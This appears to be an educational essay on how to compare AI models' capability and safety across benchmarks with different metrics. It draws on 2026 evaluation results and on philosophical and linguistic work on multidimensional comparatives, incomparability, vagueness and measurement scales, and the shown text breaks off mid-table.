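# Comparing AI models on capability and safety when evaluations use different metrics

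## Comparative claims about AI models and the scores behind them

A comparative claim about AI models is a statement that one model has more of some property than another, such as "A is more capable than B" or "A is safer than B". Developers make these claims when they release a model, and testing organisations make them when they publish rankings. Regulators have begun to need them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect standard tests to be central to deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. Comparative claims nearly always rest on scores, often from different tests, in different units, and from models run under different conditions.

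Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026 illustrates the problem fairly well. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers, ranked Neon third overall in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average over nine evaluations, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On the company's separate index for coding agents, models that write, run and correct code over many steps inside a software tool, Neon scored 59, while Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58. The average coding task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Fable 5.2.

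Buyers who agree on every number can still disagree about whether Neon is better than Fable 5.2, because each uses "better" for a different property. A laboratory that wants the strongest all-round model, and can pay for it, would say Neon is not better. A software firm that buys coding work by the task would say it is, since Neon gets about the same score for less than half the price. An office that makes slide decks might also say it is, because Neon had the highest rating so far for the presentation quality of its work.

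Even a claim that a model is cheaper needs a clear point of comparison. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertises "frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost", but does not specify what Neon costs less than. Whether Neon was cheaper than Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's previous model, depended on the date. Neon's price per token (the unit of text by which developers charge) was 50% above Carbon's discounted price, which Google offered until November 30, and 25% below Carbon's standard price.

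In public arguments about AI models, people often cite an overall rank instead of the scores behind it. In early September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on the Intelligence Index, and Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" Google's best model ranked tenth at the time, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Eight weeks later, Carbon ranked first on the index.

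### Evaluations, metrics, scores and constructs

An evaluation gives a model tasks and records what it does. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that researchers can compare many models. A metric is the rule that turns a model's behaviour into a number or grade, called its score. The construct is the property the evaluator wants the metric to measure, such as coding ability.

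FrontierCode 2.0, one of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index, consists of 132 tasks in real open-source software projects. The construct is the ability to write changes that a project's maintainer would accept, and automatic tests and a language model are used in place of the maintainer's judgment. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the metric, which combines the tests with a rubric that the language model applies. Any attempt that fails a blocking check gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 46%, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of the index in October.

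Construct validity is how well such a stand-in works, and it is sometimes poor. Eriksson and colleagues retell the case of an image model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the tube. When researchers removed those images, its performance fell by more than 20%. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) make the point with an exam on which a diligent scholar and a printed answer key would both get full marks.

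A recent test suggests that the gap matters for current models as well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. This counts against treating a high rank as fitness for a job, though it does not overturn the ranking, since the top two may still have been the best of the six.

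Metrics also differ in kind. Some are self-explanatory, like the percentage of questions a model gets right, but the time horizon is not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the procedure for measuring it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of the tasks, METR first records how long human experts take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

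A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model can run on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026) also found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount.

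| Kind of metric | What the score records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | The share of questions or tasks that the model gets right | Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 68% on HLE-Diamond, an exam of 1,000 questions |
| Preference rating | How often judges prefer the model's work to that of other models, on a scale such as Elo, which comes from chess | Artificial Analysis gave Neon 1771 Elo for presentation quality |
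| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability | METR gave GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% |
| Attack success rate | The share of adversarial attempts, or of requests attacked, that draw a forbidden response; lower is safer | Attackers get a forbidden response to 12 of 100 harmful requests: 12% |
| Reviewer's grade | A place on an ordered list of labels | Reviewers call a model's handling of harmful requests "fair" |
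| Composite index | A single number computed from scores on several evaluations | Artificial Analysis gave Neon 61 on the Intelligence Index |

### Three questions about a comparative claim

A comparative claim about AI models raises three separate questions: does it have a definite meaning, is it true, and does the evidence support it? People can mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

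"Neon is better than Fable 5.2" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a property to compare, so more testing will not settle it. "Neon would outscore Fable 5.2 on the Coding Agent Index if each ran it many times" does have a definite meaning, but the evidence for it is weak because a one-point gap could easily be chance. Artificial Analysis claimed only that Neon scores "in line with" the Anthropic models, and its numbers support that.

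A claim that one model is better than another may be true without having been tested, or false despite impressive scores. Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2023 researchers gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It regularly solved those posted before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers. If a rival had solved half of the old problems and half of the new ones, GPT-4 would have looked like the better programmer on the old problems and the worse one on the new.

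A comparative claim can prevent misreadings by stating which tasks it covers. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks where a program can check success automatically, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a wider update METR published later that month, also covered work that calls for judgment. In one exercise, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A claim about capability in general would have hidden the difference between verifiable tasks and work that calls for judgment.

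METR also said it based the Mythos claim mainly on a strong result on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information that Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview. The claim is fairly definite, though "substantial step" has no unit. It covers verifiable tasks in general, which is broader than the evidence from one task and the developer's own account. The conclusion may well be right, and readers can decide how far to trust it because METR named its evidence.

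### Four obstacles

Even after the meaning of a claim is settled, four obstacles can make it hard to support with scores. Any of them can occur without the others.

One is that the scores may have no common unit. Nothing about a rating of 1700 Elo tells a reader how many percentage points it is worth. Artificial Analysis has to decide, because its index averages ratings with percentages. On AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so Neon's overall rating of 1700 counts as 60%. The company chose those two constants, and other constants would have produced a different average. (What arithmetic a score permits at all depends on its type of scale.)

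Two things with no common unit are incommensurable, but they may still be comparable. A chess rating and a marathon time share no unit, yet a grandmaster who cannot run a mile is plainly better at chess than at running. Two things are incomparable with respect to a property only when neither has more of it and they do not have it equally.

Comparison is also difficult when models were evaluated on different tests. As of METR's May 2026 update, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a published time horizon and GPT-5.5 did not, so nobody could compare the two on that metric. Scores published under the same name can also come from different tests. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon 59 on the Coding Agent Index. Three weeks later Neon also scored 59, but Artificial Analysis put it 3 points ahead of Carbon, whose score it now gave as 55. Opus 5.5 had dropped from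 62 to 58 over the same weeks, with the same tool and effort setting. The most likely explanation is that the tests behind the index had changed, rather than the models.

Time horizons measured on METR's old and new sets of tasks are also hard to compare, because they come from different tests even though both are in hours. METR warned in May that its tasks could not support reliable measurements above 16 hours, and the November update added tasks that take people far longer.

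Testing conditions can differ even when the test is the same. Most current models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they use before answering. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, for about ten times the cost. That 23-point difference is nearly twice the 12-point gap at the time between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rival developer's model. More effort does not always improve the score. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the setting above it. Carbon scored 28.4% at high effort, so it trails Neon by 5 points or leads by 0.4, depending on which Neon result is used.

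The coding result that opened this discussion has the same weakness. Neon ran in Google's Antigravity tool and the Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, so each score reflects both the model and the tool. Such a score is useful to a customer who will use that pairing, but it is weaker evidence about the model alone.

The last obstacle is that models often rank differently on different dimensions, the respects in which a model can be more or less capable or safe. This would be true even if every measurement were perfect. When version 5 of the index came out, six models shared the lead across its nine evaluations. Opus 5.5 led three and was first overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind overall, led Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Carbon took first place overall the next day without leading in coding or in knowledge work. A composite index combines these results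 into one ranking by giving each evaluation a weight that someone has to choose.

### Two invented models

Real cases involve all four obstacles at once, along with prices, version numbers and effort settings. A small invented example makes the obstacles easier to understand.

Model A and model B each have four scores. The first is the percentage of problems solved on a coding test. The second is a 50% time horizon, as METR defines it. The third is a grade that reviewers gave each model after reading how it handled harmful requests. For the fourth, testers used adversarial prompts to try to get forbidden responses from each model, with ten tries per request for model A and one for model B.

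| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test | 98% | 94% |
| Time horizon | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Reviewers' grade for handling harmful requests | Fair | Good |
| Attack success rate | 12%, with ten tries per request | 5%, with one try per request |

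## What "more capable" and "safer" mean when there are several dimensions

Even if the coding scores and time horizons in this table are exactly right, it is unclear whether A is more capable than B, because A is ahead on coding and B on time horizon. The answer depends on what "more capable" means. Linguists and philosophers have studied the same question for "healthy", "clever" and "good", and much of what they found also applies to AI models.

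### Two accounts of the comparative

In degree semantics, an adjective such as "tall" gives each thing a degree, which is a point on an ordered scale. "A is taller than B" is true if A's degree of height is above B's. "A is tall" is true if A's degree reaches a standard that depends on the context. People can therefore agree that one building is taller than another while disagreeing about whether either is tall.

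In 1980 the linguist Ewan Klein proposed explaining comparatives through the plain adjective, without using degrees. Whether a thing counts as tall depends on the comparison class, the set of things under discussion. A model might count as capable among models that run on a phone but not among the leading ones. "A is taller than B" is then true if, in at least one comparison class, A counts as tall and B does not. Van Rooij gives some of Klein's reasons in *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons*. In many languages the comparative is formed by adding something to the plain adjective, so it makes sense to explain the plain adjective first. Degrees also require everything to fit into a single order, which is doubtful for a word like "clever".

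So far, A could count as tall and B as not tall in one comparison class, with the reverse in another. The logician Johan van Benthem proposed three constraints, the first of which forbids such reversals. The other two apply to any class where A counts as tall and B does not. Any larger class that includes the original must also have both tall and not-tall members, and so must any smaller class that still contains A and B. Van Benthem showed that, under these constraints, the comparative ranks everything in a single order, with ties allowed, so the two accounts agree for "taller".

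The two accounts give different results for words with several dimensions, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that neither handles such words well. The problem with Klein's account is easiest to see in a related one by the philosopher Hans Kamp, who considered all the reasonable ways of drawing a sharp line between what counts as capable and what doesn't. For Kamp, A is at least as capable as B if every line that includes B also includes A. One reasonable line might require 96% on the coding test, which includes A and leaves out B. Another might require a 4-hour horizon, which includes B and leaves out A. So neither model is at least as capable as the other, and "A is more capable than B" is simply false. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this account leaves models unranked whenever the dimensions conflict, and leaves no room for "more capable" to be vague.

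Degree semantics has the opposite problem, since it assumes that each model already has a single degree of capability. Christopher Kennedy, who developed a leading version of the theory, suggested that words like "large" are ambiguous. A large city is large in population or large in area, and each meaning has only one dimension. Applied to AI, this would make "capable" a family of separate words, one for short coding problems, one for long projects and so on. That fits some disputes, in which two buyers have different tasks in mind. But D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that whether a city is large can depend on population and area together. "Capable" is also used in this overall sense, and a composite index would have little point if it weren't.

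### How several dimensions make one comparative

D'Ambrosio and Hedden's own account adds an aggregation function, a rule that takes standings on several dimensions and returns an overall ordering. "A is more capable than B" is true relative to a function if the function ranks A above B. In most conversations, nobody has settled on one function. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a function admissible if it isn't clearly wrong for the purpose. A comparative claim is definitely true if it is true on every admissible function, definitely false if it is false on every one, and vague if it is true on some and false on others.

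Suppose every admissible function for the two invented models is a weighted sum, so each hour of time horizon is worth some number of percentage points on the coding test. A is 4 points ahead on the coding test and 2 hours behind on time horizon. A is therefore more capable if an hour is worth less than 2 points, and B is more capable if it is worth more. If everyone in the conversation would accept any rate from 1 to 3 points per hour, "A is more capable than B" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

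A firm that only wants short bugs fixed could reasonably value an hour of horizon at no more than 1 point. For that firm, A is definitely more capable, even though the scores are the same. Two people can also apply different admissible functions and contradict each other without either making an obvious mistake. D'Ambrosio and Hedden attribute this to vagueness, whereas some linguists take it as a sign that words like "capable" are subjective, as "tasty" is.

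Their evidence that the comparative is vague is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. They imagine Bill, who has excellent muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and a long series of possible Suzys, who all have slightly worse muscles and bones than Bill. Each Suzy has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first is clearly not as healthy as Bill and the last clearly is, but no single step seems to make the difference.

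The same thing happens if B's horizon grows a minute at a time. At 3 hours, B is worse than A on the coding test and no better on time horizon, so it is clearly less capable. At 40 hours, it is clearly more capable. With rates from 1 to 3 points per hour, the borderline cases run from 4 hours 20 minutes to 7 hours and include the actual model B. Real speakers would not agree on such exact limits, so the edges of the borderline region would be blurred too.

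The number of admissible functions depends partly on how much information the dimensions carry. If each one provides only a ranking, Arrow's theorem shows that no function meets a short list of plausible conditions, and there may be no overall ordering. Richer information allows weighted sums, of which there are infinitely many. D'Ambrosio and Hedden tentatively suggest that most words with several dimensions have more than one admissible function.

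They distinguish vagueness from a lack of completeness. An ordering is complete if, for any two things, one is at least as high as the other. Suppose a tester counts one model as at least as capable as another only if it does at least as well on every test. That rule isn't vague, but it leaves A and B unranked. By contrast, each of the weighted sums above ranks every pair of models, and the vagueness comes from having many of them.

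"Safe" may combine its dimensions differently from "capable". The linguist Galit Sassoon proposed that a person is healthy only if they meet a threshold on every dimension of health, but is intelligent if they meet the threshold on enough dimensions of intelligence. "Capable" may work like "intelligent", while "safe" seems to work like "healthy". Most people would not call a model safe if it refused to help with weapons but leaked its users' medical records.

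Sassoon tentatively applied the same rules to the comparative, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden find the results implausible. If "at least as healthy" required doing at least as well on every dimension, very few people would be comparable. Similarly, a model that was much better than another on nine dimensions of safety and slightly worse on the tenth would not count as safer. Counting the thresholds each model meets would instead rate two models equally safe if they passed the same eight of ten safety checks, even if one passed all eight by a much wider margin. So even if a model has to meet every threshold to be called safe, "safer" needs a separate rule.

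### Comparing one model's mathematics with another's coding

Setting an exchange rate between hours and percentage points means comparing one dimension with another. Van Rooij argues that people make such comparisons when they use multidimensional words such as "clever". If Sue is slightly worse than John with numbers but much better with people, van Rooij would call Sue cleverer. That makes sense only if the difference in their skill with numbers can be compared with the difference in their skill with people.

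People sometimes compare models across dimensions explicitly, as in "model A is better at mathematics than model B is at coding". Linguists study similar sentences with two adjectives, such as "the table is longer than the desk is wide", and "good at mathematics" and "good at coding" behave like two adjectives here. The comparison is easy when both sides share a unit, as length and width do. Time horizons measured separately on mathematics and coding tasks would also share a unit, the hour of human work. Percentage scores on two tests would not share a unit unless the tests were equally hard, because 90% on an easy mathematics test may take less skill than 70% on a difficult coding test.

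The linguist Alan Bale compares things that have no common unit by using a universal scale built from ranks. He divides each thing's position on its own scale, counted from the bottom, by the number of positions, then compares the resulting fractions. If A is ninth from the bottom of ten models at mathematics and B is seventh from the bottom at coding, their fractions are 0.9 and 0.7, so it is true that A is better at mathematics than B is at coding. The claim can become false without either model changing. If developers released ten more models, all better than A at mathematics and worse than B at coding, A's fraction would fall to 0.45 and B's would rise to 0.85. Anyone who makes the claim in Bale's sense therefore needs to name the set of models.

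Van Rooij has two main criticisms of this scale. The first is that the fractions make sense only if there is a finite number of positions, with a top and a bottom, and there is no greatest possible height or wisdom. This matters less for AI models, since a leaderboard is always finite. The second, which does apply to AI models, is that Bale starts with two rankings, which give only the order, and ends with numbers whose ratios are also meaningful. A model at 0.9 for mathematics would be "three times as good at mathematics" as another model at 0.3 is at coding, but the rankings don't support "three times".

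Van Rooij's alternative borrows from economists, who have long argued about whether one person's gain can be compared with another's. The theorist assigns a number to each pair of a model and a dimension, such as A at mathematics or B at coding, and then asks how much information the numbers carry, because assuming they carry less allows fewer kinds of claim.

| Scale for model–skill pairs | What can change without loss of information | Strongest kind of claim it supports |
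|---|---|---|
| Co-ordinal | All the numbers, as long as the order of the pairs stays the same | A is better at mathematics than B is at coding |
| Co-interval | The unit and the zero point, which all skills share | A's lead over B at mathematics is bigger than B's lead over A at coding |
| Co-ratio | Only the unit, which all skills share | A is twice as good at mathematics as B is at coding |

The sentence about A and B needs only a co-ordinal scale. Van Rooij suggests building one in Klein's manner, by asking which pairs in a set show a lot of the quality. A panel of judges could look at A's proofs and B's programs and decide which show a lot of ability. If the judges' decisions obeyed van Benthem's constraints from one set to the next, they would produce an ordering of the pairs. If the decisions kept reversing, they would produce no ordering, and the sentence would have no clear truth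 value. Van Rooij allows for this, since some comparisons across adjectives do seem senseless.

Doetjes's *Incommensurability* examines sentences people had written that compare two different qualities, mostly in Dutch and English and many from the internet. One writer described a dog as much smarter than it was good-looking, and another had bought peaches that were as juicy as they were heavy. Kennedy had argued that adjectives without a common unit could not be compared this way. His example is convincing, since it is very odd to say that a copy of one novel is heavier than a copy of another is old. Doetjes concludes that the two adjectives must be associated, either by convention or by the context. Looks and intelligence are often mentioned together, and juiciness and weight both make a peach worth buying. Mathematics and coding easily meet this condition, because people often discuss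 them together as skills of the same models.

Doetjes also found that these comparisons are coarse. The peach sentence implies that the fruit was very juicy and very heavy, and nobody would expect its juiciness and weight to match exactly. This counts against Bale's scale, on which a difference of one place in the ranking can make the sentence true or false. Doetjes prefers a revision of Klein's account that uses words such as "quite", "very" and "extremely". On this account, A is better at mathematics than B is at coding only if a stronger one of these words applies to A's mathematics than to B's coding. If B is only quite good at coding, A must be very good at mathematics, and if "very" is the strongest word that applies to both, the comparison is not true, whatever their ranks.

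On this account, the sentence also implies that both models are good at the skill, unless the speaker is being ironic. Bale disagrees, and points to sentences in which someone is more intelligent than Medusa is beautiful. Doetjes replies that such examples are jokes that stretch the meaning of "beautiful". The evidence consists of collected examples and speakers' reactions to them, so it shows how people use these sentences more clearly than it shows which theory is right. For a claim about AI models, the coarse reading seems the safest to rely on, because it does not depend on which other models are on the leaderboard.

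### The small-improvement argument

Comparing two models is usually easy if one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend the principle that a thing that dominates another is better overall. The comparison is harder when the dimensions conflict. In an example Kamp gave in 1975, Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two abilities. Kamp concluded that neither person is cleverer than the other until someone decides how to weigh them.

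It is tempting to say that in such cases the two are equal. The small-improvement argument is an attempt to show that they are not. Suppose that model A's developer releases A+, which solves 98.5% of the coding problems instead of 98% and is otherwise identical. The argument has three premises:

1. A is not more capable than B, and B is not more capable than A.
2. A+ is more capable than A.
3. A+ is not more capable than B.

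If A and B were equally capable, anything more capable than A would also be more capable than B. A+ is more capable than A but not more capable than B, so A and B are not equally capable. By the first premise, neither is more capable than the other, so none of the three usual relations seems to hold between them.

The argument is valid as long as "at least as capable" is transitive and "more capable" means "at least as capable, but not vice versa". The second premise follows from dominance, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first or third. Both of those rest on the feeling that neither model is obviously more capable when one does better on coding and the other on time horizon.

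Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, describe three philosophical responses to cases like this. Joseph Raz held that the two things are incomparable. Ruth Chang holds that they stand in a further relation, which she calls parity. John Broome argues that one of the three usual relations may hold, but that it is indeterminate which one. A more recent position is that one of the three always holds as a matter of logic.

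### Incomparability and parity

Raz treated the small improvement as a test of incomparability. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and one of them could improve without becoming better than the other. The main attraction of this view is that it accepts all three premises as they stand. It also explains why no weighting of the dimensions seems right, since it holds that there is no overall fact for a weighting to capture. If the view is correct, a developer who asserts "A is more capable than B" has said something false, as has a rival who asserts the reverse, and both should report the two dimensions separately.

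If two models can be incomparable in safety, a new model that is "no less safe" than the one it replaces is not necessarily at least as safe. It may be better on some dimensions of safety and worse on others, so that neither model is safer overall, but they aren't equally safe either. Developers like to describe new models as "no less safe", and most people would take that to mean "at least as safe".

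Chang (1997) accepts that none of the three usual relations holds, but argues in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that bearers of value are never incomparable and that there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose. Parity is one of these. Two models on a par would be comparable in capability even though neither is ahead and they are not exactly equal, so a small upgrade to one need not put it ahead.

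Chang's best argument is meant to distinguish these hard cases from ordinary vagueness. We can call a borderline bald man either bald or not bald, and we don't need a reason for choosing one. In a hard comparison, Chang thinks, there is still something to work out after we have listed all the permissible answers, and people who answer differently really disagree. If Chang is right, a buyer choosing between A and B has to judge what matters rather than pick a weighting at random.

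Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, reply with a series of cases. A long line of models runs from a very weak one to a very strong one, and each seems neither more nor less capable than the next. Anyone who makes those judgments will probably also deny, for each neighbouring pair, that one is capable and the other is not. Together, these denials imply that if the strongest model is capable, the weakest is too, which is absurd. This is the paradox of the heap again, so the denials must come from vagueness. To Dorr and colleagues, the denials feel no different from the original judgments about which model is more capable, and they conclude that vagueness explains both.

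That seems a strong reply to the claim that hard comparisons feel different from vague ones. It is a weaker reply to the claim that people really disagree in hard cases, because people can also disagree seriously about how to apply a vague word when the answer matters. For example, a regulator and a developer may argue for months about whether a model is "safe", and neither would be satisfied with an arbitrary choice.

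### Vagueness

Broome, the philosopher Luke Elson and others take our failure to find an answer in a hard case as a sign that the comparative is vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account shows how this would work for the two models. With rates from 1 to 3 points per hour, A is ahead on some admissible functions and B on others. The models are equal only at 2 points per hour, so "equally capable" sounds wrong even though it isn't definitely false.

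Upgrading A to A+ increases its lead over B from 4 points to 4.5, so A+ is ahead whenever an hour is worth less than 2.25 points, up from 2 for A. Some admissible rates are still above this threshold and others below it, so it is still not definitely true that A+ is more capable than B, although it is definitely true that A+ is more capable than A. The small-improvement argument mistakenly treats "not definitely more capable" as "not more capable".

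Broome has also argued that incomparability and vagueness cannot exist together in the same comparative. The argument depends on the collapsing principle. Under this principle, A is more capable than B if B is not more capable than A and it is not definitely false that A is more capable than B. The reasoning is that if there is some case for ranking A higher and none for ranking B higher, A must be ahead. If the principle is right, a vague comparative such as "more capable" does not allow incomparability.

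Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome about vagueness, give a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include only some of the crown, which nobody believes.

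Philosophers have proposed several repairs to the collapsing principle, all disputed, but the case for vagueness does not really depend on the principle. The series of Suzys, or of model Bs with ever longer horizons, is better evidence because anyone can use it to check that the comparative has borderline cases. Dorr and colleagues add that philosophers who argue for incomparability tend to hedge on the crucial claim. Kamp, for instance, wrote that it was "perhaps not clear" whether Smith is cleverer, which is how people normally talk about borderline cases.

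If the vagueness view is right, "A is more capable than B" is neither definitely true nor definitely false, because the agreed use of "capable" doesn't settle it. Stating the weights, or the kind of work, can make the claim definitely true. For example, a vendor could say that A is more capable for customers who would give up an hour of horizon to gain less than 2 points on the coding test. Anyone who accepted the scores and that way of combining them would have to agree.

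### Completeness for every comparative

Dorr and colleagues defend a more general claim, which they call Comparability. They argue that, for any comparative, if two things can both be assessed for the quality it describes, one has at least as much of that quality as the other. The principle does not apply to the heights of the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two, because numbers have no height. Nor would it apply to an image generator's skill at translation if the generator cannot translate. Many philosophers reject Comparability, but linguists mostly take it for granted.

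The first argument against incomparability comes from ordinary reasoning. The inference from "model A is not as capable as model B" to "B is more capable than A" seems trivial, as does the inference from "no less safe" to "at least as safe". If incomparability were possible, both inferences could lead from a truth to a falsehood. People don't make similar inferences about relations that clearly can fail to hold in either direction. For example, nobody who hears that a carburettor is not part of a computer concludes that the computer is part of the carburettor.

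A defender of incomparability could reply that people assume comparability whenever they use a comparative, so the steps hold only under that assumption. Dorr and colleagues test this idea with conditional sentences, because such assumptions usually remain when a sentence is placed after "if". Someone who says "if Ryan's Ferrari broke down" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But someone can say "even if A is more capable than B, it costs too much" without assuming anything about how the conflict between A and B is resolved, and it would be strange to object that the models might not be comparable.

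Their other argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which implies that if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. Suppose that A+ is capable and A is not. If B is capable, it is more capable than A. If B is not capable, A+ is more capable than B. Either way, B is comparable with one of them, but the small-improvement argument requires B to be incomparable with both.

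Defenders of incomparability could accept that models on opposite sides of that line are always comparable. But the same reasoning applies to the lines for "very capable", "extremely capable" and "one of the most capable models". They would have to rule out incomparability across every such line, even though the conflict between coding and time horizon looks the same on both sides. Their alternative is to deny that a capable model is always more capable than one that isn't, which sounds close to a contradiction.

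*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that things can be incomparable in value, so the dispute is still open. Safety thresholds also give some reason to doubt Strong Monotonicity. Suppose that "safe" means passing ten separate checks. One model barely passes all ten, while another passes nine by a wide margin and narrowly fails the tenth. Only the first is safe, yet many people would hesitate to call it safer. Dorr and colleagues could answer that these people use "safe" in one sense when they call the first model safe and in another when they hesitate to call it safer, and that the principle is only meant to hold when each word keeps one meaning. That answer is reasonable, but it means that a pass mark does not settle which model is safer in the ordinary sense.

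Dorr and colleagues argue that one of the three relations always holds between A and B, but they accept that it can be vague which one, so their view does not entitle a developer to assert that A is more capable. The view matters more when someone draws conclusions from an established comparison. If tests show that the new model is not less safe than the old one, the developer may conclude on this view that it is at least as safe. An auditor who thinks the two models could be incomparable would want to see every dimension before drawing that conclusion.

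They also explain why people so often call things equal in everyday life. A hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to object that one more term of teaching would then have tipped the balance. In such a setting, people sort things into broad groups and ignore differences within them, so "more capable" applies only between groups. Pointing out a half-point improvement draws attention to small differences and makes the grouping finer, so the premises of the small-improvement argument may never all be true in the same setting. Artificial Analysis makes this kind of coarse comparison when it says that Neon scores "in line with" the Anthropic models, and a small update to one of the models would not refute it.

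Dorr and colleagues apply Comparability to ordinary comparatives, but not to technical terms that only look like them. For example, logicians call one theory "at least as strong" as another when it entails the other, and two theories can easily be unranked in that sense. An evaluator can likewise define "more capable" as dominance on a list of tests. Gaps in the ranking would then result from the definition, and nothing would follow from them about capability in the ordinary sense. Readers who miss the definition may assume that a model that is "not more capable" than another is at most its equal, when it may be ahead on every test but one.

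The same caution applies to "A is more capable and safer than B". Dorr and colleagues treat phrases with "and" as two comparatives in one, because one book can be more edifying but less entertaining than another, so that neither is "at least as edifying and entertaining" as the other. Showing that A is not both more capable and safer than B therefore doesn't show that B is at least as capable and at least as safe as A, since A may be well ahead in capability and behind only in safety.

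## Scale types and the statements each one permits

If the two capability scores in the invented example are added, the models' ranking depends on the unit of time. With time horizons in hours, model A gets 98 + 3 = 101 and model B gets 94 + 5 = 99, so A is ahead. In minutes, A gets 98 + 180 = 278 and B gets 94 + 300 = 394, so B is ahead. In half-hours, the two models tie at 104.

When a time is added to percentage points, the choice of time unit sets the conversion rate between them. An hour counts as 1 point if time is measured in hours and as 60 points if it is measured in minutes. Stating the rate avoids this problem, because anyone who switches to minutes has to convert the rate too. At 1 point per hour, or a sixtieth of a point per minute, A gets 101 in either unit.

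Measurement theorists study which changes to a set of numbers keep all the information in them, and which statements stay true after any such change.

### From orderings to numbers

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members never agreed, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". The psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped create the loudness scale the committee used as its test case. He replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), where he proposed that there are several kinds of measurement and that the kind determines which calculations make sense.

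Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, and later David Krantz and colleagues, developed this idea into the representational theory of measurement. The theory starts with things people can compare without numbers. For example, anyone can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or lay them end to end to make a longer one. A scale of length gives each rod a number, so that longer rods get larger numbers and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers.

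Many scales meet these conditions, including metres and feet. Otto Hölder proved that any two of them differ only by a constant factor. Squaring every length would keep the rods in order but break the rule about sums, since two one-metre rods laid end to end would be assigned 4 instead of 1 + 1 = 2. A permissible transformation is a change that preserves everything the scale represents. For length, this means multiplying by a positive number.

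*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) suggests treating AI in the same way, starting with a set of systems and the relation "is at least as capable as". A single number can represent this relation only if it is complete, meaning that any two systems can be compared, because any two numbers can be. If Raz is right that some models are incomparable, no single score can represent capability. Even if Raz is wrong, the relation provides only an order. Laying rods end to end has no obvious counterpart for AI, since two models working together do not have the sum of their separate capabilities.

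### Four types of scale

Stevens classified scales by the transformations they permit, into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. The nominal scale is the weakest, and its numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, adds absolute measurements, such as a number of children, which need no unit. Stevens had treated counts as ratio scales.

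| Scale type | Permissible transformations | Example | A statement that the scale permits |
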